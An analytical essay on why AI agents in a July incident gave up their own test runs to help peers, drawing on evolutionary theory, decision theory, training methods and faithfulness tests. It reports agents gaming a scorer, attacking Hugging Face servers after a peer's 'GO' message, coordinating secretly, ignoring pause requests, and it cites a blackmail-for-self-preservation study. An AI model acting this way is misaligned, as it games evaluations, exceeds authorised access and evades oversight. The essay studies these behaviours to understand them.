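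Some male wild turkeys court females in teams, and only the dominant male mates. In 2005 Alan Krakauer used genetic tests on turkeys in California to work out what the helpers gained. A helper gave up about 0.9 offspring, the average for a male courting alone, while the dominant male fathered about 6.1 more than he would have alone. Teammates' relatedness averaged 0.42, a little less than that of full brothers. Since 0.42 × 6.1 is about 2.6, well above the 0.9 the helper gave up, a gene for helping can spread even though the helper has no offspring of his own.

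Hamilton's rule describes which genes become common over many generations, and no such process took place among the agents in July. An agent that passed left no more copies than one that failed, and the test didn't change the model. So although copies of a model share all their parameters, that doesn't justify setting r to 1 and predicting that an agent will give up its run whenever the others together gain more than it loses.

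Training is the closest thing a model has to natural selection, and it needn't favour models that help their copies. In the podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that agents that had shared a reward in training might help one another much as relatives with shared genes do. Cotra answered that developers can also train agents to compete. Developers have long trained game-playing programs against each other, often against copies of themselves. These copies learn to beat one another even though they are as closely related as any two agents in July.

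### What a volunteer has to care about

Even without an evolutionary argument, we can ask how much an agent would have to care about the others for a sacrifice to make sense. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own task. It can give up its own chance of passing and instead run an experiment whose result raises each of N other agents' probability of passing by d. The expected number of passes among the others then rises by N × d.

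Let w be the weight the agent gives to another agent's pass compared with its own. At 0 it cares only about its own score, and at 1 it cares about every agent's score equally. It volunteers when

w × N × d > p

If w is 0, the left side is also 0, so an agent whose objective counts only its own score will never volunteer while it has any chance of passing, no matter how many others it could help.

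Now suppose there are 300 others and each becomes one percentage point more likely to pass, which adds three passes on average. An agent that puts its own chance of passing at 2% will volunteer if w is above about 0.007, so it can value its own pass more than a hundred times as highly as anyone else's and still volunteer. An agent that puts its chance at 90% will volunteer only if w is above 0.3. The table also gives the weights for a less useful experiment. All the figures are invented.

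| The agent's own chance of passing | Weight needed if each of 300 others gains 1 percentage point | Weight needed if each gains 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 3 |

In the bottom right corner, the agent would have to care three times as much about each of the others as about itself.

A poisoned agent misunderstood the scorer and thought it had almost no chance of passing, so it needed to care only a tiny bit about the others to volunteer. Someone who knew how OpenAI really scored the test would see it give up a nearly certain pass, and would conclude that it cared about the others roughly 45 times as much as it needed to. By its own estimate, the agent gave up very little, like a driver who hands a parking ticket with an hour left on it to the next person. Few people would call that a sacrifice, even though it is kind.

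Many volunteers gave up only part of their chance of passing. If an agent is about to submit with a 50% chance of passing, and a trick with the scorer adds a 10% risk of spoiling the submission, the agent gives up five percentage points. If the same 300 others each gain one point, the trade is worthwhile for an agent that values another agent's chance about 0.02 times as much as its own.

### Nothing left to lose

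The volunteers may have thought their own chance was exactly zero, in which case we need not assume that they cared about the others at all.

Some of the agents' reasoning fits this explanation. The agent that had to accept "permadeath" noted that the scorer might reject even a successful attack, and continued (raw) "That's why help". KAM1196A nearly wrote out the inequality: "Oracle has high value to many; our firstflag error lowers own value." It then concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice".

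But having nothing to lose doesn't give an agent a reason to help. If p and w are both 0, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and the agent has no more reason to run the experiment than to sit idle until its budget runs out. To explain why it acted, we also have to assume that it had at least a slight preference for helping, or for doing what others ask.

Some of the agents that took risks also seem to have thought they could still pass. In the first wave on 9 July, one of them set up a report on the grading for the others. It began by considering that its attack might work: "if exploit succeeds, task ends" (raw). It then considered whether it could use the result itself, if it still had its tools after submitting. It decided that "Usually final terminates" and set up the report anyway. The agent expected nothing in return, so even a small risk to its own pass should have stopped it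 if it cared only about its own score.

The explanation that the helper had little to lose fits the ordinary help on the board better. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase one agent as asking itself whether another's success would improve its own score. It didn't find a way, but thought that helping would be altruistic and that it had plenty of budget for exploratory work. Helping took little from this agent because it had budget to spare, not because its own run was hopeless, but it still had to give others' success some weight to help at all.

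### Help in return

An agent that cares only about itself can have a good reason to help others if they will help it later. Biologists call this reciprocal altruism, and it can occur between unrelated animals. Helping is worthwhile if the chance of a return favour, multiplied by the value of that favour, is greater than what the agent loses by helping.

Agents could reasonably have traded favors on the board, since most kept one name and could remember who had helped them, and many ran for days. Of about 63,000 messages that weren't pieces of files, almost 25,000 used a format that named the sender or the recipient, and the investigators think they missed many more. Yet explicit trades, such as the pact between two agents to look after each other's files, were rare.

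If agents had helped mainly to get help in return, we would expect more bargains like this. These bargains could be unspoken, since friends rarely say what they expect in return. But we would also expect agents to keep track of favours and to stop helping those that never returned them. Wijk and colleagues describe no agent doing this.

We would expect free-riding too. Results were on the board for anyone to read, so an agent could have let others do the general research and spent its whole budget on its own task. Wijk and colleagues defined free-riding slightly more broadly, to include agents that urged others to do the broadly useful work while keeping to their own tasks, or that got agents with different tasks to help with theirs. They noticed neither, although a small fraction of agents did stay focused on their own tasks.

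This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour that included helping peers but not free-riding. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so they could easily have missed agents that quietly did less than their share.

An agent also gains from free-riding only if it has something better to do. Most agents on the board had an impossible task, so another day of honest work on it would gain them nothing. Their best hope was a general way past the scorer, and working towards one hardly reduced their own prospects. Under these conditions, an agent with w at 0 might well do its share.

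The recruiters are harder to classify. They persuaded other agents to take risks while keeping their own runs, and would have benefited from whatever the volunteers learned. A selfish agent would do that, but so would one that wanted the best result for everybody, because it makes sense to risk the runs with the least to lose and keep the long ones. The transcripts might show which kind of agent they were, if some recruiters ran low on budget before the mass stop on 12 July. At that point, a recruiter acting for the group should have run one of the experiments itself, while a selfish one should have found a reason not to.

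Self-interested reciprocity can't explain why some agents risked something just before they submitted. Their runs were about to end, so nobody could return the favor, and a good reputation was no use to them. They may have been reciprocating help they had already received, which could be what KAM1196A meant by "fairness". But reciprocating at that point no longer improves an agent's score, because it already has the benefit and is about to leave. Game theorists call this the last-round problem, in which players who care only about their own payoffs stop cooperating when they know there will be no next round. An agent that reciprocates in the last round is following a norm that the payoffs alone don't support.

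### A shared objective

The agents could also have cooperated because they had the same goal. Wijk and colleagues write that agents with impossible tasks shared the objective of finding a general way to trick or tamper with the scorer.

A common objective can mean that individuals have similar goals or that they share one goal. Commuters stuck behind a fallen tree all want the road clear and will help each other drag the tree away, but each wants to get to their own job. The players in a football team share the goal of the team winning, so a defender can be happy with a win in which he was sent off.

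Similar goals are enough to explain most of the cooperation. A general trick would have helped every agent on the board, including the one that found it. The reasons agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face also fit this explanation. Besides information about the scorer, 89 of the 100 agents in the labelled sample hoped to find solutions or other agents' records of similar tasks, either of which could have improved an agent's own score.

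An agent that counts only its own pass has no further use for a trick once it has submitted its answer. A shared objective can therefore explain the last-minute experiments only if each agent counts the others' passes as much as its own, which means setting w to 1 in the model.

If w were 1, the agents would have been much more willing to sacrifice their runs than they were. An experiment that brought the others three extra passes would be worth any one agent's run, even if that agent was certain to pass. KAM1196A would not have tried to delay its experiment for two hours just to keep its budget. EARLY[big]'s hesitation is harder to interpret, because a long run is also valuable to the team, and an agent with w at 1 might have saved it for a better use. But EARLY[big]'s worry about "our chance" suggests it was thinking of its own score.

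Agent 49903 is the best evidence against a fully shared objective. It withdrew over a risk that it put at perhaps 20%, and in the passage that Wijk and colleagues quote, it never multiplied the benefit by the number of agents that might share it. The new trick could also have rescued the agent's own submission if the flag turned out to be wrong, so the passage reads like a calculation about its own score alone. Yet the same agent had proposed sending the others reports it would never see.

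In the Dwarkesh interview, Cotra said that the agents would take a loss if it greatly helped the rest, but not if it helped only a little. She thought this limit on their altruism was "very human", but we would expect it from anything that gives others' payoffs a weight between 0 and 1 relative to its own. Krakauer's turkeys, for example, would do badly if they gave up 0.9 offspring so that a brother could have one more. Sensitivity to costs is therefore a reason to think that the agents weighed their own losses against others' gains, but not that their motive was human.

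### Choosing for all the copies

Nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, which gives an agent one more way to volunteer without caring about the others at all.

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two selfish players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

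Now suppose the other player is an exact copy, with the same information and the same way of deciding. The two will make the same choice, so the outcomes with 5 and 0 points can't happen. Each will get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

Philosophers disagree about what a selfish player should do here. According to causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice causes. The copy is in another room and the player can't affect it, so defecting is still better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out an alternative, functional decision theory, in 2017. They argue that the two players are running the same decision procedure, and that each should ask which output of that procedure would have the best results. Since the output is the same in both rooms, each should cooperate.

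The same argument can apply to volunteering. Suppose 301 copies each have a 90% chance of passing, and one of them, chosen at random, will be asked to give up its run so that each of the other 300 gains one percentage point. Before a copy knows whether it will be chosen, it can compare two policies. If all the copies would refuse, its chance of passing stays at 90%. If all would agree, it has 300 chances in 301 of gaining a point and one in 301 of giving up its run, so its overall chance of passing rises to about 90.7%.

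Each agent therefore does better under a policy of volunteering, even if it cares only about its own score. The policy is worthwhile whenever N × d exceeds p, the same condition as for an agent that sets w to 1. An agent that reasoned this way would behave like a perfect team player among its copies while giving their scores no weight.

The difficulty comes once the agent learns that the draw has chosen it. Refusing would now be better for its own score, and nothing it does can change the draw. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent should still keep to this kind of policy. In a standard example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert and can tell whether the traveller would pay for the rescue after reaching town. The driver leaves behind a traveller who would refuse, so it is better to be the kind of person who pays. Critics answer that paying is simply a loss for a traveller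 who is already in town.

Correlated choice would explain why the investigators saw no free-riding, because a copy that decides to let others do the work can expect the rest to decide the same. It would also explain help that nobody could return. But the July agents were much less alike than the players in the example. They had different tasks and histories, and some had far larger budgets than others. Recruiters did not choose at random either. An agent with little budget left could tell it was likely to be asked, while one with days left could usually expect to be spared. Both would find the policy attractive only if they reasoned as if they didn't yet know their own budgets.

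Copies can also act alike without taking their similarity into account. Cotra told Patel that if there were 1,200 of him in 1,200 rooms, seeing what one did would be strong evidence about what the others would do. This is true of the agents whatever their reasons were, even if they were all following a habit.

Functional decision theory requires an agent to choose as it does because its copies will choose the same way. None of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published contains this step. The closest example is a mistaken conclusion by PHASEONE10841. When other agents began to post on the board, it concluded, in the investigators' paraphrase, that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment and were a collective. It seems not to have realised how much they were following its own example.

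Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks decision theory is relevant. Platformer quotes him as writing that the story would have seemed too neat as fiction, with AIs "doing strange decision-theoretic and absurd-maximizing things we didn't train them to do". The remark fits the reading Rao attributes to him, though he doesn't name a theory in it.

Rao's list of rival mechanisms also includes rules of thumb for shared tasks and the effect of whatever an agent has just read. He also worries that Mowshowitz's framework can fit any result. If the agents reason correctly, that counts as confirmation, and if they are wrong about the scorer, he says, their mistake can still count as sophisticated reasoning because a well-designed test would have worked as they supposed.

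Rao shows that the incident gives us little reason to prefer functional decision theory, not that the theory is wrong about the agents. Mowshowitz could reply that an agent may follow the theory without writing it down, as a good cyclist balances without doing physics. But then the evidence has to come from behaviour, and the theory predicts the same behaviour among copies as a strong concern for others would. The predictions differ when an agent can help something that doesn't reason as it does, because concern for others could still lead it to help, while the argument from copies would no longer apply.

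### Where the weight comes from

In the simplest payoff account that fits the July cases, each agent puts a small positive weight, w, on other agents' passes. Suppose w is 0.05 and the others stand to gain three passes in total, which is worth 0.15 of a pass to the agent. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing will volunteer, and one that expects to pass will refuse. The same weight can explain why 49903 withdrew. Suppose its trick had raised each of 300 agents' chances of passing by half a percentage point, or 1.5 extra passes in total. At a weight of 0.05, this is worth 0.075 of a pass to the agent, less than the 0.2 it thought it might lose.

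Such a number is easy to find after the fact, because nobody knows the real values of d and we can choose ones that fit. The account would be more useful if someone estimated w from one set of agents and used it to predict what others did. Agents often stated their budgets and sometimes their chances, so the transcripts might allow a rough version of this. If agents facing similar costs and benefits behaved as though their weights were very different, that would be evidence against the account.

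The recruiters' arguments suggest that the model is missing something. When ARVO36861B pressed KAM1196A, its first two arguments amounted to saying that p was 0 and that N × d was large, which the model can represent. But ARVO36861B also appealed to a promise, and KAM1196A itself brought up fairness and obedience, none of which are in the model. We could add payoffs for keeping promises and for obedience, but adding a payoff for every reason an agent gives would only restate its reasons in numbers.

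Even a small weight needs an explanation. Economists usually take people's preferences as given and work out what follows, and the model treats w the same way. This shows that a poisoned agent needed to give the others very little weight, but not why a program that was supposed to pass its own test gave them any. It may have picked that up in training, since Dwarkesh recounts that OpenAI was teaching an AI model to collaborate with other agents.

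## How training could produce agents that help the group

If the July agents valued one another's scores, they must have learned to, because nobody wrote a rule telling them to. The sociologist Or Rubin, whose analysis i24NEWS reported in November, suggests three ways this could have happened. A model that has learned to be agreeable may give in when others press it. A model that learns from human writing is trained on many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice. And some training rewards a group of agents for a joint result, so losing one agent can increase that reward. Rubin offers these as hypotheses, and more than one could be true.

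None of these ways of training requires an agent to feel loyal. The critics who attribute the behavior to incentives think this kind of training is a reason to drop human terms altogether. Whether they are right depends on what the training changed in the model.

### Learning to say yes

In the last stage of training a chatbot, companies usually have people, or a program that predicts people's ratings, compare its answers, then train it to give more answers like the better-rated ones. People tend to like being agreed with, so this training partly rewards agreement, whether or not the user is right. Engineers call the result sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.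 Participants in the paper's experiments also rated the sycophantic answers as better, which gives companies a reason to keep producing them.

A tendency to give in to users could also lead a model to give in to other agents. A message from shared storage reaches the model as text, just as the user's instructions do, and the model has to work out whom to obey. Agents can get this wrong with people too. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports that in a two-week trial with twenty researchers, some agents obeyed people who were not their owners.

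OpenAI also trains its models to work as subagents, which are helpers that another agent launches to do part of a job. A subagent is supposed to follow that agent's instructions. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to others.

A reader's reply to the forum post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that such deference could extend to following orders without understanding the job. If a company grades each subagent on whether the whole job succeeded, following orders earns the reward as long as the coordinator is competent. Working out how its own part fits in would only take the subagent extra effort. Over many jobs, training would favour agents that simply follow the instructions in the messages around them.

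The reply compares such agents to ants, which follow scent trails without knowing what the colony needs. This ignorance is also why slave-making ants can put other ants to work for a different colony. The writer doesn't know whether OpenAI grades subagents this way. Two published training methods, WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO, appear to, but a third, Kimi's PARL, does not.

An agent trained this way could give up its run without valuing the group. It would only need a habit of following instructions and someone to tell it to give up the run.

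OpenAI describes a case in which one message from another agent was enough for an agent to drop its objection. The first agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's servers but stopped itself, writing "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, although the second agent had no more right to authorise an attack than the first. OpenAI is now building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

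The example is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because the agent already wanted to run the code and "GO" only removed its objection. Anderson suspects that this happened more widely, since most agents probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' messages may have worked partly by justifying what they were inclined to do anyway. Agents followed requests to stop less reliably. In one message that OpenAI quotes, an agent complains that another had "ignored our pause requests".

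KAM1196A and EARLY[big] are better evidence, since other agents talked them into something they had resisted.

### A situation that reads like a team

To predict the next word in human writing, a language model has to learn what people usually do in a given situation. When a captain in a story asks for volunteers, for example, a likely continuation is that someone steps forward, and people in such stories rarely ask about pay.

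In July, an agent that opened the board found others with the same problem, who thanked one another, announced deadlines and asked for volunteers. They looked a lot like a team in trouble. When the agent then received a request to run a risky experiment, agreeing and giving a reason that a person would give were natural continuations. Once it had written that it would run the experiment, it was likely to do so. Its acceptance then went on the board and made the group look even more like a team to the next reader.

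Learning from human writing explains some details that payoffs alone don't. Agents apologised for false alarms and promised one another credit, although neither behaviour could improve a score. Both are common in human writing about people working together.

But the text that models learn from is also full of deserters, freeloaders and people who call the police. The hypothesis therefore has to explain why the board produced so many volunteers and almost no informers. Models from different companies learn from much the same text, so if text were enough to explain their behavior, we would expect them to treat one another in much the same way. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that they don't, because agents in experiments that Anthropic published in August cooperated much less smoothly than OpenAI's agents had in July.

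That comparison involves different tasks as well as different models, and there is counterevidence. Anderson cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. OpenAI's models are therefore not the only ones willing to team up without permission, though they may be more willing.

Even a good match with human behaviour would not show that a model decides as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of agents can reproduce the overall level of cooperation in a human experiment without reproducing how the individuals behave.

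Some people worry that future agents will imitate the July incident. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026*, a forum post, proposes that companies stop training on newer text because it may contain traces of agents coordinating in secret. A reader objected that the core problem was reinforcement learning, not the text used in training. HPIM can't have learned from accounts of the incident, which hadn't happened yet, but its successors can. That will make it harder to tell whether they are imitating those accounts or acquired the habit in another way.

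### When the reward is the group's total

Human writing gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning makes some of them more common. Many of the methods that companies use for this build on a rule that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. In its simplest form, it is

Δθ = α × R × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. The term beginning with ∇θ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. R is the reward, α is a small number that sets the step size, and Δθ is the resulting change in the parameters. After each run, the rule changes the parameters to make the agent's actions more likely, and the change is larger when the reward was higher.

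The rule leaves open whose success counts towards R, so the developers have to choose. Suppose five agents are working on separate tasks. One of them can keep its run, with a 50% chance of passing, or end it with an experiment that gives it no chance of passing but raises each of the other four agents' chances from 20% to 50%. (These figures are invented.)

| Choice | Agent's own expected reward | Group's expected total |
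|---|---|---|
| Keep the run | 0.5 | 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3 |
| End the run | 0 | 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 |

Let q be the probability that the agent ends its run, and suppose a single parameter θ controls it through the S-shaped curve q = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). On this curve, the direction term is 1 − q when the agent ends its run and −q when it keeps it. If we multiply each term by its reward and by how often that choice occurs, and add the two, the average update is

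Δθ = α × q × (1 − q) × (R_end − R_keep)

Since α, q and 1 − q are positive, q rises or falls according to the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Suppose the agent initially ends its run 10% of the time, and α is 1. If the reward is the agent's own result, the difference is −0.5 and one average update lowers q to about 9.6%. If the reward is the group's total, the difference is +0.7 and q rises to about 10.6%. After enough updates, the agent with the individual reward will almost never end its run in this situation, and the agent with the shared reward will nearly always end it.

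In general, a shared reward reinforces an agent's choice to end its own run whenever the other agents gain more in total than it loses. An agent that valued every other agent's pass as much as its own would make the same choice, but the reward formula has no term for what an agent values.

Developers can also mix the two kinds of reward. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* cites OpenAI's training of a team of five agents to play the video game Dota 2, which used a setting called "team spirit". The setting ranged from 0, where each player's reward depended only on its own performance, to 1, where each player received the team's average reward. With five players, a team spirit of 0.2 makes a teammate's reward count about 0.05 times as much as the player's own. In the payoff account, a weight of 0.05 on other agents' passes was enough to fit the July cases. This shows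 that an ordinary training setting could produce a weight of that size, but the match is not evidence, because the other figures in the payoff account were invented.

The post suggests that OpenAI trained HPIM in a similar way, with several agents that each had an answer to submit, could talk to one another, and received the group's total score. It argues that ordinary subagent training would not be enough, because a subagent that submits no answer has no score to give up. On this account, the agents in the July test would have done what had worked in training, even though the test had no shared score.

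This could also explain some help that is otherwise puzzling. The post cites Cotra's account of agents that had solved their tasks legitimately and had no fear of being poisoned, but still helped the others. If training had rewarded only their own results and favoured short runs, we would expect them to submit their work and stop.

One commenter doubted that companies train models with a shared reward, since they typically reward a model for its own answer when a program can check it. Agents can also struggle to learn generosity from a shared reward. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied agents that each needed the same key to open their own door, and the group received a bonus if every door was opened. Several standard methods failed to teach the agents to leave the key for the others. Training can only reinforce actions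 that an agent sometimes takes. A language model would have a head start because it has already learned from human writing what helping looks like and would probably try it now and then.

### What is known about HPIM's training

In May and June, OpenAI ran the reinforcement learning that contributed to HPIM. OpenAI says that, for some tasks, it lets models delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. For most tasks, the agents are supposed to work alone. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated assignments on the board as instructions.

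Agents also collaborated in training when they were not supposed to. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. According to OpenAI, a board often began when an agent left a note in a shared system, perhaps as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note, infer that it was not alone and start using the same place to communicate. HPIM was in training while the first big board existed, so the agents that rebuilt one in July came from a model that could have learned the habit during training.

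OpenAI thinks the habit began as a side effect of training with the official tool, where working with other agents is useful, and that further training reinforced it. In one of the training runs behind HPIM, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

Training could produce agents that help each other even without a shared reward. OpenAI illustrates the agents' messages with an invented example containing "answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?". The agent gives away one answer and asks for another in the same message. The simplest form of the training update credits every action in a run with the run's final reward. If the agent gets the answer it needs and passes, training makes the whole message more likely, including the part that helped another agent.

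The sacrifices are harder to explain by training on individual results, because an agent that gives up its run and fails gets no reward to reinforce what it did. Agents might still have learned a habit of helping in training, where it did little harm to their own results, and carried it over to a test where it could make them fail. Otherwise, something else must have taught them to accept the loss, possibly a shared reward.

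OpenAI doesn't say in either of its two accounts how it divided rewards among agents that worked together. It also removed some details of HPIM's training and use from the METR–Redwood report, and the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose. The main assumption of the shared-reward hypothesis is therefore unconfirmed.

*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, another forum post, treats the agents' behaviour as strong evidence of what OpenAI had rewarded. But an agent that had learned to obey, one that was imitating a team and one that had learned from a shared reward could all have agreed to the same experiment, so we can't tell from what the agents did in July which reward produced it.

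### Does a training story replace the motive?

If OpenAI published the full training history and confirmed that it had used a shared reward, someone who dislikes human terms could say that this fully explained the sacrifices, because the update favoured agents that ended their runs when the group gained more. That explanation includes no motive, so it would be a good answer to anyone who thinks only loyalty could have produced such behaviour.

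The lack of a term for motives in the training formula would not show that the agents had no motives. The formula has no term for grammar or computer security either, yet models trained with similar rules can write working cyberattacks.

Biologists have long distinguished how a behaviour evolved from what triggers it. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started its journey south on the night of 25 August. Part of the answer is evolutionary, because a bird that eats insects would starve there in winter. Another part is that shorter days and the arrival of a cold air mass triggered its departure that night. Both explanations are correct, and a full answer needs both.

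*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* compares training to raising a child, who first imitates others and later learns from praise and correction. If parents reward their daughter for being kind, she may become a kind adult or may just learn to act kindly when somebody is watching, and we can't tell which from her upbringing alone.

Similarly, training might leave an agent with a habit of following instructions, as in the comparison with ants, or with something closer to concern for others. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* describes how such concern could arise by mistake. If an agent has learned to predict which situations bring reward, and it represents its own success in almost the same way as a similar agent's, it may come to treat the other agent's success as rewarding too. The post calls this "proto-empathy". An agent would be especially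 prone to this confusion with copies of itself working on similar tasks, though nobody has shown that it happened in HPIM.

An agent with proto-empathy would have a motive to help, even though it acquired that motive through an error in training. An agent that only followed instructions would not have the group's success as a goal, so it would be wrong to say that it acted for the others' sake. Training would explain how both agents came to be that way.

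### Taking away one cause at a time

Rubin's hypotheses lead to different predictions if we remove the requests, the team-like setting or the shared reward. The table treats each as if it were the only cause.

| Change | Deference | Imitation of human text | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks for or assigns a sacrifice | Sacrifices almost stop | They continue if the situation still resembles a team in trouble | They continue when the others stand to gain enough |
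| The requests stay, but nothing else suggests a team | They continue | They become much rarer | They continue if the agent knows that others can use the result |
| A new version of the model learns only from individual rewards | They continue if training still rewards compliance | They continue | They become rare |

The July record contains something close to the first change. Nobody ordered the first experiments on the scorer, as noted in the reply about ants. This is evidence that deference wasn't the only cause. Pressure from recruiters may have mattered later, but recruiters also looked for agents with little left to lose, so we can't tell how many would have volunteered without being asked.

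Only a company that trains models of this kind can easily make the last change, but there is a precedent. Anderson describes Claude models lying to rivals and forming illegal cartels in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to business training and partly to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. OpenAI could similarly train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were rewarded for one agent's success or the whole group's.

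*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents often did one another favours despite having separate objectives and no explicit incentive to cooperate. They might have learned to do so from shared rewards in earlier training, and giving them separate goals in a test would not be enough to remove that influence.

Researchers would also have to vary how much the others would gain. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that in a group of copies, an agent that weighs the stakes can behave exactly like one that follows a fixed rule. If the benefit to the others fell almost to zero, an agent that had learned from the group's total should stop volunteering, while one that had only learned to volunteer would continue.

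## Whether the agents' own words show why they acted

Experiments to test why the agents acted take time and access to the models, but we already have the agents' notes. In them, the agents wrote that they should help their peers, obey the collective and sacrifice their runs. If those were their real reasons, that settles much of the argument.

Before KAM1196A agreed to its risky experiment, it wrote that "continuity and fairness says go". This could be an accurate report of why it agreed, if something in the model worked like a concern for fairness and led to the decision. The sentence could also have helped cause the decision, since a model's notes become part of the input for what it writes next. Or it may have made no difference, if the model would have agreed whatever it wrote.

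What an agent writes can affect what it does next, even if the writing doesn't accurately report why it acted. Rao compares an agent's notes to a mathematician's scratch paper, which records the mathematician's thinking and then influences it. Mistakes on the paper influence later thinking too. For example, the agents wrote that the scorer was "causal" and acted on this for days, although it was false. A line about fairness could push an agent towards a sacrifice even if no concern for fairness had produced the line.

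### Changing the words and running the model again

To find out whether a sentence matters, we can change it, leave everything before it as it was, and let the model carry on from there. *Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out this test for AI agents. An agent gets a question q, writes the steps s₁ to sₙ, and gives the answer

a = f(q, s₁, …, sₖ, …, sₙ)

The tester replaces step sₖ with a step s′ₖ that contradicts it, and the agent writes all the later steps again:

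a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ)

If the answer changes after a tester edits a step in the model's reasoning, the edit may be the reason. But a model's output is partly random, so its answer sometimes changes without an edit. The tester therefore needs to rerun both the original and edited versions many times.

Rao suggests a similar test for agents like those in July: replacing their narration with "working on it". If an agent still opened the same files and ran the same commands, he would call the narration "UI exhaust", text that matters only to the people watching.

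An edit can also change a model's decision just because the new wording is odd. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) controls for this with a placebo, an edit that changes the wording but keeps the meaning. For KAM1196A, the placebo might read "going is only fair", and the real edit "fairness doesn't matter here". If both edits changed its decision equally often, the sentence's meaning would not explain the changes.

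Predicting the new answer before making an edit also helps, because a model that merely gets worse afterward may be confused. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits that should lead to one particular answer and checks whether the model switches to it. If we edited an agent's notes to read that the others already had the information, we would expect the agent to refuse the experiment and keep working on its task.

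Without reruns, we can check only whether an agent's reasoning is coherent. *RFEval* (2026) makes coherence one of two conditions for faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects how a model really reached its answer. The other condition is that inserting contrary reasoning changes the model's conclusion. KAM1196A's reasoning is coherent enough, since the agent weighs its budget against the benefit to others and decides in favor of one, but a made-up justification would be coherent too.

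### Causes that models leave out

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's reasoning from adding a known influence on its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In the second kind of test, researchers ask a question once on its own and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

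*Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 reasoning models and found 10,276 answers that the hints had influenced. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates come from an AI judge. A second grading method gave an average of 82.6% and reversed the order of two related models, raising the smaller from 56.9% to 80.2% and lowering the larger from 81.0% to 71.9%.

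We can't apply any of these rates to HPIM. But an agent is probably even less likely to mention a habit from training, such as accepting any assignment, than these models were to mention the hints, because the habit doesn't appear in the text the agent has just read, as the hints did.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that a cause a model doesn't mention can still influence its answer through what it writes. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint ("A professor thinks the answer is (B)") made a model at least ten percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the beginning of that chain, and let it finish 100 times.

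The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, although it had not been given the hint. Usually no single sentence was responsible. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which facts to bring up and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which these models often use when they start to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

Something similar could have happened in July. If training had made an agent inclined to agree, the only signs might be which drawbacks it listed and how soon it stopped expressing doubt. Each sentence it wrote could look reasonable, and none would mention that inclination.

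### Deleting a motive

Macar and colleagues also tested whether a stated motive causes the act that follows it, using the scenario in which an AI called Alex can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Models in this position write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which people quote as evidence that AI wants to survive.

For each of four models, researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. At each sentence, they had the model write a different one and continue from there, 100 times. A model often returns to an idea a few lines after it is removed, so they kept removing the idea until it stayed away and counted the removals. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals, sooner than any other kind.

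They then compared what the models did with and without the idea, using a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ p′(x) × ln(p′(x) / p(x))

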